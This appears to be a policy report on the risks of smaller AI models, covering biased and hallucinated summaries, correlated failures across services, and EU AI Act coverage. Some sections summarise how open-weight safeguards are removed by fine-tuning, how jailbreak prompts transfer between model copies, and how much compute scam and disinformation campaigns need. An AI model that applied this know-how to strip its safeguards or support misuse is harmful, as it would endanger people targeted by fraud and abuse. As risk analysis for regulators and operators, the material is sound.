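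Google's Gemma3-1B is a third the size of Apple's model but invented a link in only 6 per cent of the same scenarios, so size doesn't explain these results. According to The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted*, 72 per cent of the Apple model's inventions and 59 per cent of Gemma's matched common prejudices. Multiplying each model's two rates gives a stereotyped invention in about 11 per cent of scenarios for Apple's model and 3.5 per cent for Google's. A company could therefore have reduced this harm by choosing or training a better model that was no larger.

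The feature runs on hundreds of millions of devices, but nobody can use these percentages to estimate how many harmful summaries it produces. AI Forensics wrote the scenarios to be ambiguous and accessed the model through Apple's tool for app developers, so the results don't show how often real messages cause the same mistake. Apple has also introduced new models since the tests.

A model can treat people unequally without writing anything false. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, took 617 records of older people's care needs from a London council and made a male and a female version of each. Two small open-weight models, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B, summarised both versions. Llama 3 showed no significant differences. Gemma used about 5 per cent more physical health terms and about 8 per cent more mental health terms for men than for women.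 In one pair of summaries, the man had "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19", while the woman had "health complications".

Rickman also searched the summaries for diagnoses that were missing from the original records and found only 18, out of about 1.6 million chances for one to appear. Gemma's bias came mainly from leaving things out, so the model would have passed an accuracy test that looked only for false statements.

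A 5 per cent difference in wording would be hard to see in any one record, but it matters across thousands because the errors are all in the same direction. If a model regularly understated women's needs, care could gradually shift towards men. Random understatements would also make some men and some women lose out, but the council would still divide care about evenly between the sexes. Rickman argues that a shift towards men could happen but did not measure anyone's care. Social workers also meet the people they assess, which should correct some of the false impressions.

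Failures can also fall mostly on one group. If the smaller model failed on 21 per cent of requests in a less common language and 1 per cent of other requests, as in the earlier example, 500,000 people would see about four failures a month each, and everyone else would see one every five months. If the frontier model failed 1 per cent of the time for everybody, all 2 million extra failures would fall on this group. The formula would give the same total however these failures were distributed, so the estimate needs a separate line for each group that might have a high failure rate.

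Wider effects on society have been argued about more than measured. Terren (2025) argues in *Beyond Safe Models* that harm depends heavily on the setting in which an organisation uses a model, including the organisation's incentives, its oversight, and whether people can challenge a decision. This is plausible and fits the care example, but Terren offers no measurements. Bengio and colleagues chose to focus the 2026 edition of their report on frontier risks and left out bias, which the 2025 edition had covered. Researchers have measured bias in several small models, but they still need to track what happens to the people whose messages and records those models summarise.

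### Does a sum of small harms amount to systemic risk?

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, offer a way to decide when harms like these threaten a whole system. They draw on research into financial crises, where the failure of one bank can bring down others, and propose four criteria:

- **Scale and scope.** The harm affects a large part of a system.
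- **Collective harm.** The damage is greater than the sum of what individuals suffer, for example because people stop trusting an institution.
- **Irreversibility.** Some of the damage may be impossible to undo.
- **Complexity.** Connections between parts of the system let a failure spread in ways that are hard to predict.

They also describe four levels at which such a risk can arise. Only one depends on a single model, and none requires a frontier model. The last column gives illustrative examples.

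| Level | How the harm arises | Possible example with a smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many services rely on the same model | A phone's built-in model, which many apps use |
| Several models | Models with similar data or designs fail in similar ways | Small models with the same teacher |
| Model and platform | A large platform spreads or amplifies what a model produces | An image generator inside a social network |
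| Model and institution | A bank or public body relies on a model in its decisions | A model that summarises care records for a council |

Suppose the advice assistant's 2 million extra failures are unrelated mistakes about bills. They meet the first criterion, since they affect a service with 10 million users. They don't clearly meet the others, because the total harm is just the sum of many late fees, people can recover from a late fee, and one mistake doesn't cause another.

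Hacker and colleagues treat systemic risk as more than an accumulation of local failures, so a sum of small harms doesn't meet their standard, however large it is. They don't say how many criteria a risk must meet, so someone could argue that scale alone is enough, but that would be hard to reconcile with the rest of their account. They also accept that a very serious error may not be systemic if it remains exceptional, and give the example of ChatGPT falsely linking a Norwegian man to child murder.

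The same number of failures could meet it if they were connected. If the assistant gave everyone the same wrong deadline for claiming a benefit, hundreds of thousands of people might miss it together. The benefits office would then receive a large number of appeals at once, and claimants who had never used the assistant would wait longer for their money. Some people might lose their homes while they waited, and an apology and a late payment would not undo that. Estimating how likely many deployments are to fail together requires separate evidence.

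Biased summaries are a harder case. If one model understated women's needs in every council that used it, the harm would be large and connected, and could be difficult to reverse after years of unequal care. Hacker and colleagues classify large-scale discrimination as systemic for reasons like these. They also classify false statements as systemic, because large numbers of them could erode trust in information generally.

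Their reasoning is sound, but they only argue that trust would erode and don't measure whether it has. They applied the framework to discrimination, false statements and environmental damage, and found that all three could qualify. The framework would be more convincing if it excluded some large-scale harms, and a regulator would need to set thresholds before using it. It is most useful for identifying what to look for beyond a count of failures, such as errors in one direction, harm to people who aren't users, and irreparable damage.

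A harm can be serious without being systemic. Twenty million dollars a month in late fees would be a good reason to act, whether or not the harm was classed as systemic.

### Misuse with small models

The formula works badly for deliberate misuse. A fraudster who gets a model to write a scam email counts the result as a success, and the victim may never have used the model. A few thousand requests from one criminal can also do more damage than millions of ordinary ones.

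In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026) examined whether misuse requires a large model. Puri, a researcher at the policy research organisation RAND, collected the scores of more than 5,000 open models on six benchmarks and tracked how large a model had to be to reach a given average score. The size needed to average 35 per cent fell about tenfold in a year. Puri acknowledges that developers sometimes tune models to do well on benchmarks, so the size needed for real tasks may have fallen less.

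Puri then estimated the computing power that four harmful campaigns would need with models of fewer than 30 billion parameters:

1. Puri chose a real case for each campaign to set a realistic scale. They were an email fraud that cost the company Ubiquiti more than $46 million in 2015, a network of automated accounts that posted about 65,000 tweets around the Brexit referendum, an app that made fake nude images, and scams that use cloned voices.
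2. Puri broke each campaign into emails, posts, images or spoken replies, and measured the computation needed to produce one of each on an Nvidia V100, an older data-centre chip.
3. A simulation varied the number of items, their length and the size of the model to give a range for each campaign.
4. Puri widened each range by a factor of ten in both directions, to allow for steps the simulation had left out and for more efficient software.

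A single V100 or an Apple M2 Ultra, a desktop computer chip, could handle much of each range. Ten V100s would cover even the highest estimates, and Puri found that they would cost only thousands of dollars second-hand. A lack of computing power is therefore unlikely to stop someone who wants to run such a campaign.

Puri also compared the campaigns with five legitimate uses of AI and reports that all five need more computation, but the published figures don't fully support this. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, so even the smallest version of the tweet campaign, with 50,000 posts of 50 tokens and a 2-billion-parameter model, would take about 10^16 FLOP. Puri estimates that transcribing a day of calls at a small call centre takes 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP, at least a hundred times less. Screening a company's email for scams would also take less computation than the campaign.

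The policy conclusion holds despite this problem. Predicting the structures of several hundred proteins takes 10^17 to 10^18 FLOP by Puri's estimate, and training a product recommendation system takes even more. A limit on computing power low enough to stop the campaigns would therefore also stop much ordinary research and business.

The study didn't show small models succeeding in any of these campaigns, which is its main gap. Puri acknowledges this and adds that models that can't yet do the work probably soon will. There is some evidence that small models can do parts of it. In an experiment Puri cites, open models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. But a fraud also needs access, accounts and a way to move the money. The email simulation, for instance, assumes that the attacker already controls company email accounts.

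The Ubiquiti fraud and the Brexit accounts also predate modern language models, so people could run such campaigns without them. A small model therefore adds harm only by making the campaigns cheaper, larger or more convincing, and Puri did not estimate how much harm it adds.

At least one lightweight model has clearly caused harm. The original DeepNude app, which turned photographs of clothed people into fake nudes, used a small image model that ran on ordinary hardware. People downloaded it more than 95,000 times within a week of its release in 2019, and copies stayed online after its original page closed. The case shows that a small model can be seriously misused, but not what a small language model can do, because DeepNude used a specialised image model.

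Most evidence on language models concerns opportunities for misuse. The security companies SentinelOne and Censys spent 293 days studying open models on computers that anyone can reach over the internet (Reuters report in Carrier Management, 2026). They found thousands, many of them variants of Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Criminals could take over these computers to write spam or scam messages without any AI company noticing. The researchers did not show how often this happens or how well it works.

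### Why safeguards help more against accidents

Developers can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, admit uncertainty and ask for missing facts. These safeguards work well against accidents because ordinary users have no reason to remove them. Someone asking about a pension, for example, wants a correct answer and benefits if the model checks their age first. Many users probably also lack the skill to remove them, so the main concern is people with a strong motive.

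Those people can run an open-weight model without the separate filters that a hosted service adds. They can also fine-tune it on examples of the answers they want until it stops refusing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a few dozen examples and a few minutes can be enough.

Most misusers don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because one skilled person can do it and publish the result for everyone else to download. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. A safeguard that stops 99 per cent of users is therefore still useful against accidents, but much less useful against misuse if the other 1 per cent can share their modified models.

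Developers are trying to make safeguards harder to remove, for example by training the model so that weakening its refusals takes far more work. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the best methods for removing dangerous knowledge from a model withstand only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning. That would hold up only a casual misuser. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a user can sometimes restore the missing knowledge by including it in the prompt. It also describes encryption that would let a model run only with permission, though nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of frontier models.

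Open weights are not the whole problem, because closed models have some of the same weaknesses. *The Open-Weight Paradox* points out that researchers removed safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's commercial fine-tuning service. But unlike the provider of an open-weight model, the provider of a hosted model can watch for suspicious fine-tuning, close an account or withdraw the model.

The failure rate of an open-weight model's published version is a fair guide to accidents among people who use that version. To estimate the harm from misuse, testers have to fine-tune the model themselves, as an attacker would, and measure what it can do afterwards. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* warns that nobody yet has a rigorous way to estimate the worst result, because a real attacker may have better data or more patience than the testers.

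## Checking whether many deployments can fail together

An estimate of average harm is the same whether 1,000 failures are spread evenly over 100 months or all happen in one of them, but the second case is usually much harder to cope with.

Suppose 1,000 services each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure in any month. The expected number of failures is 10, whether or not the services share a model. Sharing affects how far the number varies from month to month:

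variance = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ]

Here *n* is the number of services, *p* is the chance that each one fails, and *ρ* is the correlation between the failures of any two services. The part before the square brackets is the variance if failures are independent. The brackets account for each service's correlation with the other *n* − 1, so even a weak correlation matters when there are many services. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, a measure of how far a typical month is from the average.

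| How failures are linked | Average failures a month | Standard deviation | What the months look like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 10 | 3 | Usually between 4 and 16 failures |
| Weakly linked (ρ = 0.1) | 10 | 32 | Depends on the kind of link |
| Fully shared (ρ = 1) | 10 | 99 | None in 99 months out of 100, then 1,000 at once |

If specialists could repair 30 services a month, independent failures would almost never overwhelm them, but a failure shared by all 1,000 services would leave 970 still waiting for repair after the first month. Customers would also have no working service to switch to. However, a fault that breaks every service at once is easy to notice, and one correction may fix them all.

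The correlation alone doesn't determine how bad the worst month is. If ten unrelated models each supported 100 services, and each model's failure took down all 100, the correlation would be about 0.1. A hundred services would fail together roughly one month in ten, but all 1,000 would almost never fail together. If instead the services failed independently in nine months out of ten, and in the tenth they all received an update that either worked perfectly or, 1 per cent of the time, broke them all, the correlation would again be 0.1. But all 1,000 services would fail together about once every 83 years.

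In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) found that correlations between pairs of models can understate how often all of them fail together. All 67 models tested, from frontier models to small open-weight ones, failed on the same 5.2 per cent of a set of maths problems. A standard statistical method based on the pair correlations predicted 2.3 per cent. The result rests on only 17 problems, and a mistake in the answer key would make every model look wrong at once. Still, it is a good reason to measure how often all models fail together instead of inferring it from pairs.

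### The theory of algorithmic monoculture

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm or very similar ones. The name comes from farming, where one disease can destroy the harvest of a region that grows a single crop. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even without such a shock.

In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate. The firms then choose in random order, each taking its highest-ranked remaining candidate. The firms' own rankings have independent errors, but if both use the algorithm, their rankings have the same errors.

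When both firms use the algorithm, the second one hires from a list whose mistakes the first has already acted on. With its own ranking, it would take a fresh look at the remaining candidates. The theorem needs two conditions:

- When two independent and equally accurate rankings disagree about the best candidate, the first choice on either list is better on average than the second choice on that list.
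- The firm that chooses second does better if the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Under these conditions, no matter how good the firms' own rankings are, there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose to use, even though they would hire better people overall if neither did. This applies to an algorithm that is only somewhat better than the firms' own judgement, since a nearly perfect one would improve hiring even if both firms used it.

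A company that picks a cheap and popular model could similarly make the best choice for itself while making the whole market more fragile. But the proof depends on firms competing for a limited number of candidates, and giving one person good advice doesn't leave less for others. For advice services, the theorem is therefore a reason to worry about incentives, but regulators can't use it to estimate the size of the risk.

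Raghavan has since argued, with Hedden, that monoculture is less of a problem than critics suppose (*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, 2026). A common objection is that a shared algorithm could shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people without one is the same whether or not firms share an algorithm. With three candidates and two jobs, one person always misses out. The runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the second, so one rejection doesn't guarantee another.

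They add that discrimination may be easier to find in one algorithm than in many. But they accept that several independent algorithms can bring more information to a decision than one equally accurate algorithm, though a combination of them might do as well. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) also finds no serious risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models.

The argument about fixed places is convincing for jobs but doesn't apply to wrong advice. Nothing fixes the number of people who miss a benefit deadline in a given month, so a shared error can raise it far above its usual level. A second opinion also doesn't help if the second service gives the same wrong date.

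### How often different models make the same mistakes

Language models often make the same mistakes, even when they come from different companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

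Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. Accurate models also shared more mistakes with each other, even after the researchers controlled for company and design. As smaller models improve, they may therefore become less useful as checks on one another.

Company names can be a poor guide to which models are alike. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them.

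*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tests something closer to advice. Models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but voting often failed to select the correct answer. Some of this agreement probably comes from plausible wrong options, which open questions don't have. Forecasts don't have such options either, yet *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older frontier models, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.

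Shared mistakes are worst for people whom every available system fails. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) looks for such cases in 11 datasets, using commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the tone of a text. On one set of spoken digits, systems from Microsoft, IBM and Google each failed on 22 to 47 per cent of recordings. All three failed on 12.9 per cent of recordings, compared with the 2.7 per cent expected if their failures had been independent.

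Improving a system did little for these cases. Cases that the other two systems also got wrong made up 27 per cent of a system's mistakes before it improved, but only about 10 per cent of the mistakes that the improvement corrected. The average failure rate can therefore fall while the same people still have no system that works for them.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern among real job applicants. It studied about 4 million applications to 156 employers that used pymetrics, a company whose algorithms score people on how they play online games. Of the 522 people who applied for ten positions, 4 per cent, or about 20 people, were not recommended for any. The average rejection rate across positions was 41.8 per cent. If ten decisions at that rate were independent, only about 0.02 per cent of people would be rejected by all ten,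 though this is a rough comparison because rates varied between positions.

Bommasani and colleagues also examined an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejection by every employer was about as common as it would be if the employers had decided independently. This supports the idea that sharing a vendor matters, but the two sets of jobs differed. Pymetrics also reused each person's game results for up to 330 days, so shared data may explain part of the pattern. Nobody knows whether the people whom pymetrics rejected everywhere would have done the work well.

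### When one model checks another

A company may hope to catch a small model's mistakes by having another model check its answers. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how well two models can cover for each other, using 15 open-weight models that judged the same true and false claims. The chance that both make the same mistake is:

chance that both fail = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

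The first term is the chance that both models fail if their failures are independent, and the second is the effect of correlation. Pairing models from different families instead of the same one cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly. The models were wrong so often that many of their errors would have overlapped by chance.

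Correlation matters more when failures are rare. In the advice example, the smaller model fails on 2 per cent of requests and the frontier model on 1 per cent. Suppose the frontier model checks every answer and misses a mistake whenever it would have failed on the same request.

| Correlation between failures | Requests on which both fail | Number a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02% | 40,000 |
| 0.26 (different families) | 0.38% | 760,000 |
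| 0.36 (same family) | 0.52% | 1.04 million |

Using a model from a different family would prevent about a quarter of the joint failures, a much bigger improvement than Gorbett and colleagues found. But 760,000 joint failures is still 19 times as many as a company would expect if it assumed the models failed independently. These correlations come from true-or-false claims, so the figures for advice could be quite different. Checking every answer would also cost $4.0 million a month, more than the smaller model saves.

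### Do copies of a model share weak points?

An attacker gains most from a prompt that works on many services. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, tested how far weaknesses carry over from one model to another. They used models with 1 billion parameters:

1. They took 25 collections of training data, each with three separate runs of pretraining, the stage that comes before post-training.
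2. They gave each of the 75 resulting models the same safety training twice, with the examples in a different order each time. This produced 150 models.
3. They sent 3,212 hostile prompts to every model and collected 20 responses to each.
4. For each pair of models, they compared how often each prompt got past the safeguards, and corrected the correlations for random variation in the responses.

They also took the 10% of prompts that most often broke one model and measured how often those prompts broke the other. The last column compares the prompts' success rates on the two models.

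| What the two models share | Correlation of weaknesses | Success on the second model, relative to the first |
|---|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 | 99% |
| The same data, but separate runs | 0.811 | 93% |
| Neither data nor run | 0.779 | 92% |

Training models separately gives some protection against an attacker who relies on a single attack template. The best of 91 templates on one model was also the best on the other in 67 per cent of pairs from the same training run, but in only 27 per cent of pairs from separate runs. Separate training gives little protection against an attacker with a few hundred good prompts, which would still work about 93 per cent as often. Also using different training data adds very little protection.

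The copies from one run differed only in the order of their safety-training examples. Companies that fine-tune a model for different purposes change it much more, so the 0.984 may be too high for their models. Fine-tuned copies probably still share many weak points. They can also have new ones, since fine-tuning on harmless data weakened refusals in the distillation experiments described earlier. A company that adapts an open-weight model should test its version against known attacks on the original as well as new ones.

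The researchers found a similar gap between copies and separate runs in models with 150 million and 300 million parameters, but they tested no model larger than 1 billion parameters. Their automatic grader also missed many refusals. It put the average success rate of the hostile prompts at 53 per cent, but a check of its labels suggested about 28 per cent. The gap still appeared in human labels for four of the models.

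### Lessons from finance and from outages

Finance is a useful comparison because institutions that look safe individually can all be exposed to the same loss. *AI and systemic risk*, by Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, summarises their report for the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system. They warn that if many firms use similar models, they may react to events in the same way and amplify market movements. A few AI providers can also become single points of failure, and good early results can lead people to trust a system too much. These risks are plausible, but the article doesn't measure how likely they are.

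The main lesson for AI services is to look for common exposures as well as testing each service. The comparison with banks doesn't extend to how trouble spreads. In a financial crisis, a bank that sells assets in a hurry can push down prices and weaken other banks. A wrong answer from one advice service doesn't normally make another service wrong, so if several fail together, a common cause is the more likely explanation, and removing it may end the failure quickly.

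Agents that pass their output to one another could be an exception. *Beyond Single-Agent Safety* (Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues, 2025) argues that a mistake can spread through a chain of models as each accepts the previous one's output. It also warns that a supervising model may share the biases of the models it monitors. The paper doesn't test its theory.

Outages are a simpler comparison. On the morning of 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had problems, which Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls unusual. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error and Anthropic an infrastructure issue, while SpaceXAI, which develops Grok, reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre. SpaceXAI apologised to the "compute partners" affected, but nobody has confirmed a common cause. Either way,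 a company that kept Claude as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both at once.

Worse answers are harder to notice than an outage because the model keeps responding. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three infrastructure bugs that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Users began to complain in early August, but their reports looked much like ordinary variation in feedback, and Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late August. One bug affected some requests to Claude Haiku 3.5, a smaller model, between 26 August and 5 September, according to a company notice that Willison (2025) quotes.

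The best-documented shared failures of smaller models are therefore limited. The Haiku bug affected only some requests. Apple's false news summaries reached more people, but they were separate mistakes in one company's product. Neither was a large failure across many independent services. This is only weak evidence that such failures are rare, because people often don't know which model an app uses, so a shared fault might look like scattered complaints about unrelated products.

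### Listing what each service depends on

An operator can look for common causes of failure in advance by listing what each of its services depends on. The most relevant levels of systemic risk here are the first two that Hacker and colleagues describe, a single shared model and several similar models.

| Dependency | What to record | Shared cause to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Exact version, compression method, and any model it was fine-tuned or distilled from | The main model and the backup are both fine-tuned copies of one open-weight model |
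| Updates | Who releases them, when they arrive, and whether the operator can delay or reverse them | Every service receives the same update overnight |
| Suppliers | The model's provider, the hosting company and the data centre | Two providers rent computers in the same building |
| Filters and checkers | The model behind each one, and its own base model | A filter and the model it checks have the same base |

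The list should also include shared sources of information. Two unrelated models that read the same outdated benefits guide will probably give the same wrong deadline.

For each entry, the operator should ask what else would fail if it did. If the answer includes the backup, the backup offers little protection against that fault. (Whether the law should require a backup is a separate question.)

Suppliers may not know or reveal where a model came from, so operators may need to test whether two models are related. Chang and colleagues identified which of 75 pretraining runs a model came from 98 per cent of the time, using its responses to 50 hostile prompts. They haven't shown that this works when models from the same run have been fine-tuned differently. A close match would therefore be a good reason to question a supplier, but a poor match wouldn't prove that two models are unrelated.

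The operator also needs to measure how often the main model and the backup fail on the same request. The earlier comparison of 2,300 prompts gives this figure if both models answered the same prompts. If the models failed independently, at rates of 1 and 2 per cent, both would fail on the same prompt about 0.5 times on average, so most tests of this size would find no shared failures. A correlation of 0.26 between their failures would produce about nine shared failures, enough to show that the backup has many of the main model's weaknesses.

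Gorbett and colleagues describe a check that takes less work and doesn't need an answer key. The operator gives two models a claim and its opposite, such as "the deadline is before 1 May" and "the deadline is 1 May or later". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them, so if both models do this, they share an error. The check misses cases where both models accept only the false claim, so it gives only a minimum count of shared errors.

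Even a complete list covers only one operator's services. The advice company could find that its main model and its backup are unrelated and still not know that 999 other services use the same main model. A provider can count the customers of a model it hosts, but it may not know who is running copies of an open-weight model it has released.

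## Finding which rules already apply

EU law regulates both smaller AI models and the products that use them, though it doesn't generally require anyone to count the services that depend on such a model. The AI Act distinguishes between a model, which is the trained program, and a system, which is the product people use, such as an app with a model inside it. An operator has to check the rules for both.

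### Is it a general-purpose model?

The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, images or video. The 8-billion-parameter model from the earlier table is well above that threshold, at 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, while the 3.8-billion-parameter model is slightly below it. These criteria are only a guide, so a model trained with less compute still counts if it can competently do a wide range of tasks.

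Many smaller models are therefore covered. According to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold by July 2025, and another 126 that might be above it.

Article 53 sets the basic duties for providers of these models but no minimum level of robustness. Providers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office, which supervises them, and explain the model's abilities and limits to companies that build on it. The documentation must include the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but providers don't have to publish that figure. They also need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data.

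Providers of open-weight models can have even fewer duties. If a provider uses a free and open licence and publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, it does not have to prepare the technical documentation or the explanation for other companies. It still needs the copyright policy and the training summary. A small firm that builds on such a model may therefore have no legal right to learn how the model performed in tests.

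Different versions of a model can fall under different rules. The Commission treats every version a provider develops from the same large pretraining run as one model. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) adds that a smaller variant still counts as general-purpose if the larger model it came from did. If a provider quantises its own frontier model, the quantised version should therefore keep the frontier duties. A student model that the provider trains separately on a teacher's outputs would probably count as a new model with its own compute total.

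The rule about versions also affects compliance deadlines. Models on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. A release with a new name can get this later deadline if it comes from an old pretraining run, but outsiders may be unable to tell which run it came from.

A company that modifies someone else's model usually doesn't take on the provider's duties. As a guide, the Commission treats the company as a provider if the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that is 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP, equivalent to training it on another 5 trillion tokens. If the company can't find or estimate the original compute, the threshold for a model outside the systemic-risk class is a third of 10^23 FLOP. A graphics processor sustaining 50 trillion operations a second would take about 21 years to reach this lower threshold.

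Compression and light fine-tuning fall far below these limits, but both weakened refusals in the experiments described earlier. A company that makes such a change has no duty under Article 53 to document it, and the original provider may not know about it.

### Is it in the systemic-risk class?

Article 55 adds much heavier duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk in the Act's narrower sense. The provider must test the model (including with hostile prompts), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model from theft.

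A model belongs in this class if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes this once training compute passes 10^25 FLOP. A provider can contest the presumption with evidence that its model is less capable, but good safeguards are not enough, because the test is about what the model can do without them.

The 8-billion-parameter model is far below the threshold, so the Commission doesn't expect its provider to notify anyone or to meet the extra duties unless the Commission designates the model individually.

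The threshold was still 10^25 FLOP in early December 2026. In February, LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal Commission note listed a review of the threshold among the year's priorities. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update by April. The law that amended the Act in July did not change the threshold or the Commission's power to revise it.

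Raising the threshold would remove more models from the class, and lowering it enough to include small models would add hundreds that few people use. For a widely used smaller model, the criteria for individual designation matter more than the threshold. The same internal note listed work on the systemic-risk criteria as a low priority.

### Can the Commission designate a model because of its reach?

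The Commission can place a model below the threshold in the systemic-risk class if it has capabilities "or an impact" equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Annex XIII, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, lists seven criteria for this decision. Five concern the model itself, such as its parameters, training data and test results. The other two concern reach:

- whether the model has a high impact on the EU market because of its reach, which the Commission must presume once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it
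- the number of registered end-users, for which the annex gives no figure.

A model that passes 10,000 business users is presumed to have a high impact on the market, but the Commission must still weigh the other criteria before placing it in the systemic-risk class.

The number of registered business users is also a poor measure of how many people a model reaches. The advice company serves 10 million people but counts as one business user of the model it buys. A model used by ten such companies could reach 100 million people and still be 9,990 business users short of the threshold. An open-weight model that people download may have no registered users, and app developers who use the model built into a phone may have registered with the phone's maker for other reasons. The criterion works best for hosted models that many small businesses use.

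The European Commission's *Article 52* requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of confidential information. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have published a list naming any designated model, so no smaller model can be cited as a precedent for designation because of reach.

### The dispute over Article 3(65)

Even a model with a huge number of users might not qualify as posing a systemic risk. Article 3(65) of the EU AI Act defines systemic risk as "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must also be able to spread at scale to products that use the model, and it must significantly affect the EU market, because of either the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, rights or society.

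Parts of the Act support a broader view. Recital 110 links systemic risk to reach as well as capabilities. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 111*, a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant market impact "due to its reach". But the premise of that same sentence is that systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities. Recitals explain an EU law's purpose and can't override its articles, so the broader view needs support from the articles. The best support there is the phrase "or an impact" in the designation rule.

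Hacker and colleagues argue that the EU AI Act's systemic-risk rules cover a model only if it has high-impact capabilities and also poses a systemic risk as Article 3(65) defines it. They set out three ways to read the word "specific" in that definition. The last column of the table applies each reading to wrong advice from a widely used smaller model.

| What must be specific to the most advanced models | Effect of this reading | Is the wrong advice a systemic risk? |
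|---|---|---|
| The kind of risk | Excludes many risks, since older models can also assist with cyberattacks or disinformation | No |
| The level of risk (probability combined with severity) | Includes risks that are much greater with advanced models, such as help with biological weapons | No |
| A capability that advanced models have, even if weaker models share it | Includes false statements and large-scale discrimination | Possibly |

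Hacker and colleagues would like the law to be more open, but they conclude that the reading based on the level of risk prevails. The Commission assumes in its guidelines that only the most advanced models have high-impact capabilities. The Act also identifies these capabilities through benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough to qualify.

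That conclusion is probably right, but oddly, it means the advice assistant's mistakes fall more clearly outside the definition as the smaller model becomes less reliable. In the illustrative example, the smaller model fails twice as often as the frontier model, so the risk of bad advice is greater with the less advanced model and can't be specific to advanced ones.

They also object that the class keeps changing. Suppose a bank adopts a model that is among the most advanced at the time. Two years later the bank still uses it in the same way, but newer models have overtaken it. The model no longer has high-impact capabilities as the Act defines them, so it can leave the class even though the danger to the bank's customers hasn't changed.

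This is a strong objection to the definition, but in practice a model could not leave the class as easily as it implies. A model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP stays above the threshold however old it gets. To get it out of the class, its provider would have to convince the Commission that the model no longer matches the most advanced ones, and the Commission could refuse. A designated model also stays in the class until the Commission reassesses it, and its provider can request a reassessment only after six months.

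Hacker and colleagues accept that lawmakers may have good reasons to limit the heavier duties, such as sparing small companies or concentrating enforcement where it matters most. They want the Act to state those limits separately, instead of implying that less advanced models can't pose systemic risks. That would be clearer, but it wouldn't by itself bring any smaller model under Article 55.

### When the use makes a system high-risk

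The AI Act's main robustness requirement applies to AI systems, regardless of the size of the models they use. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it for as long as the system is in use. The system must cope with errors and faults, for example by having a backup, and resist attempts to manipulate it. The provider must state the system's accuracy, and how it was measured, in the instructions for use.

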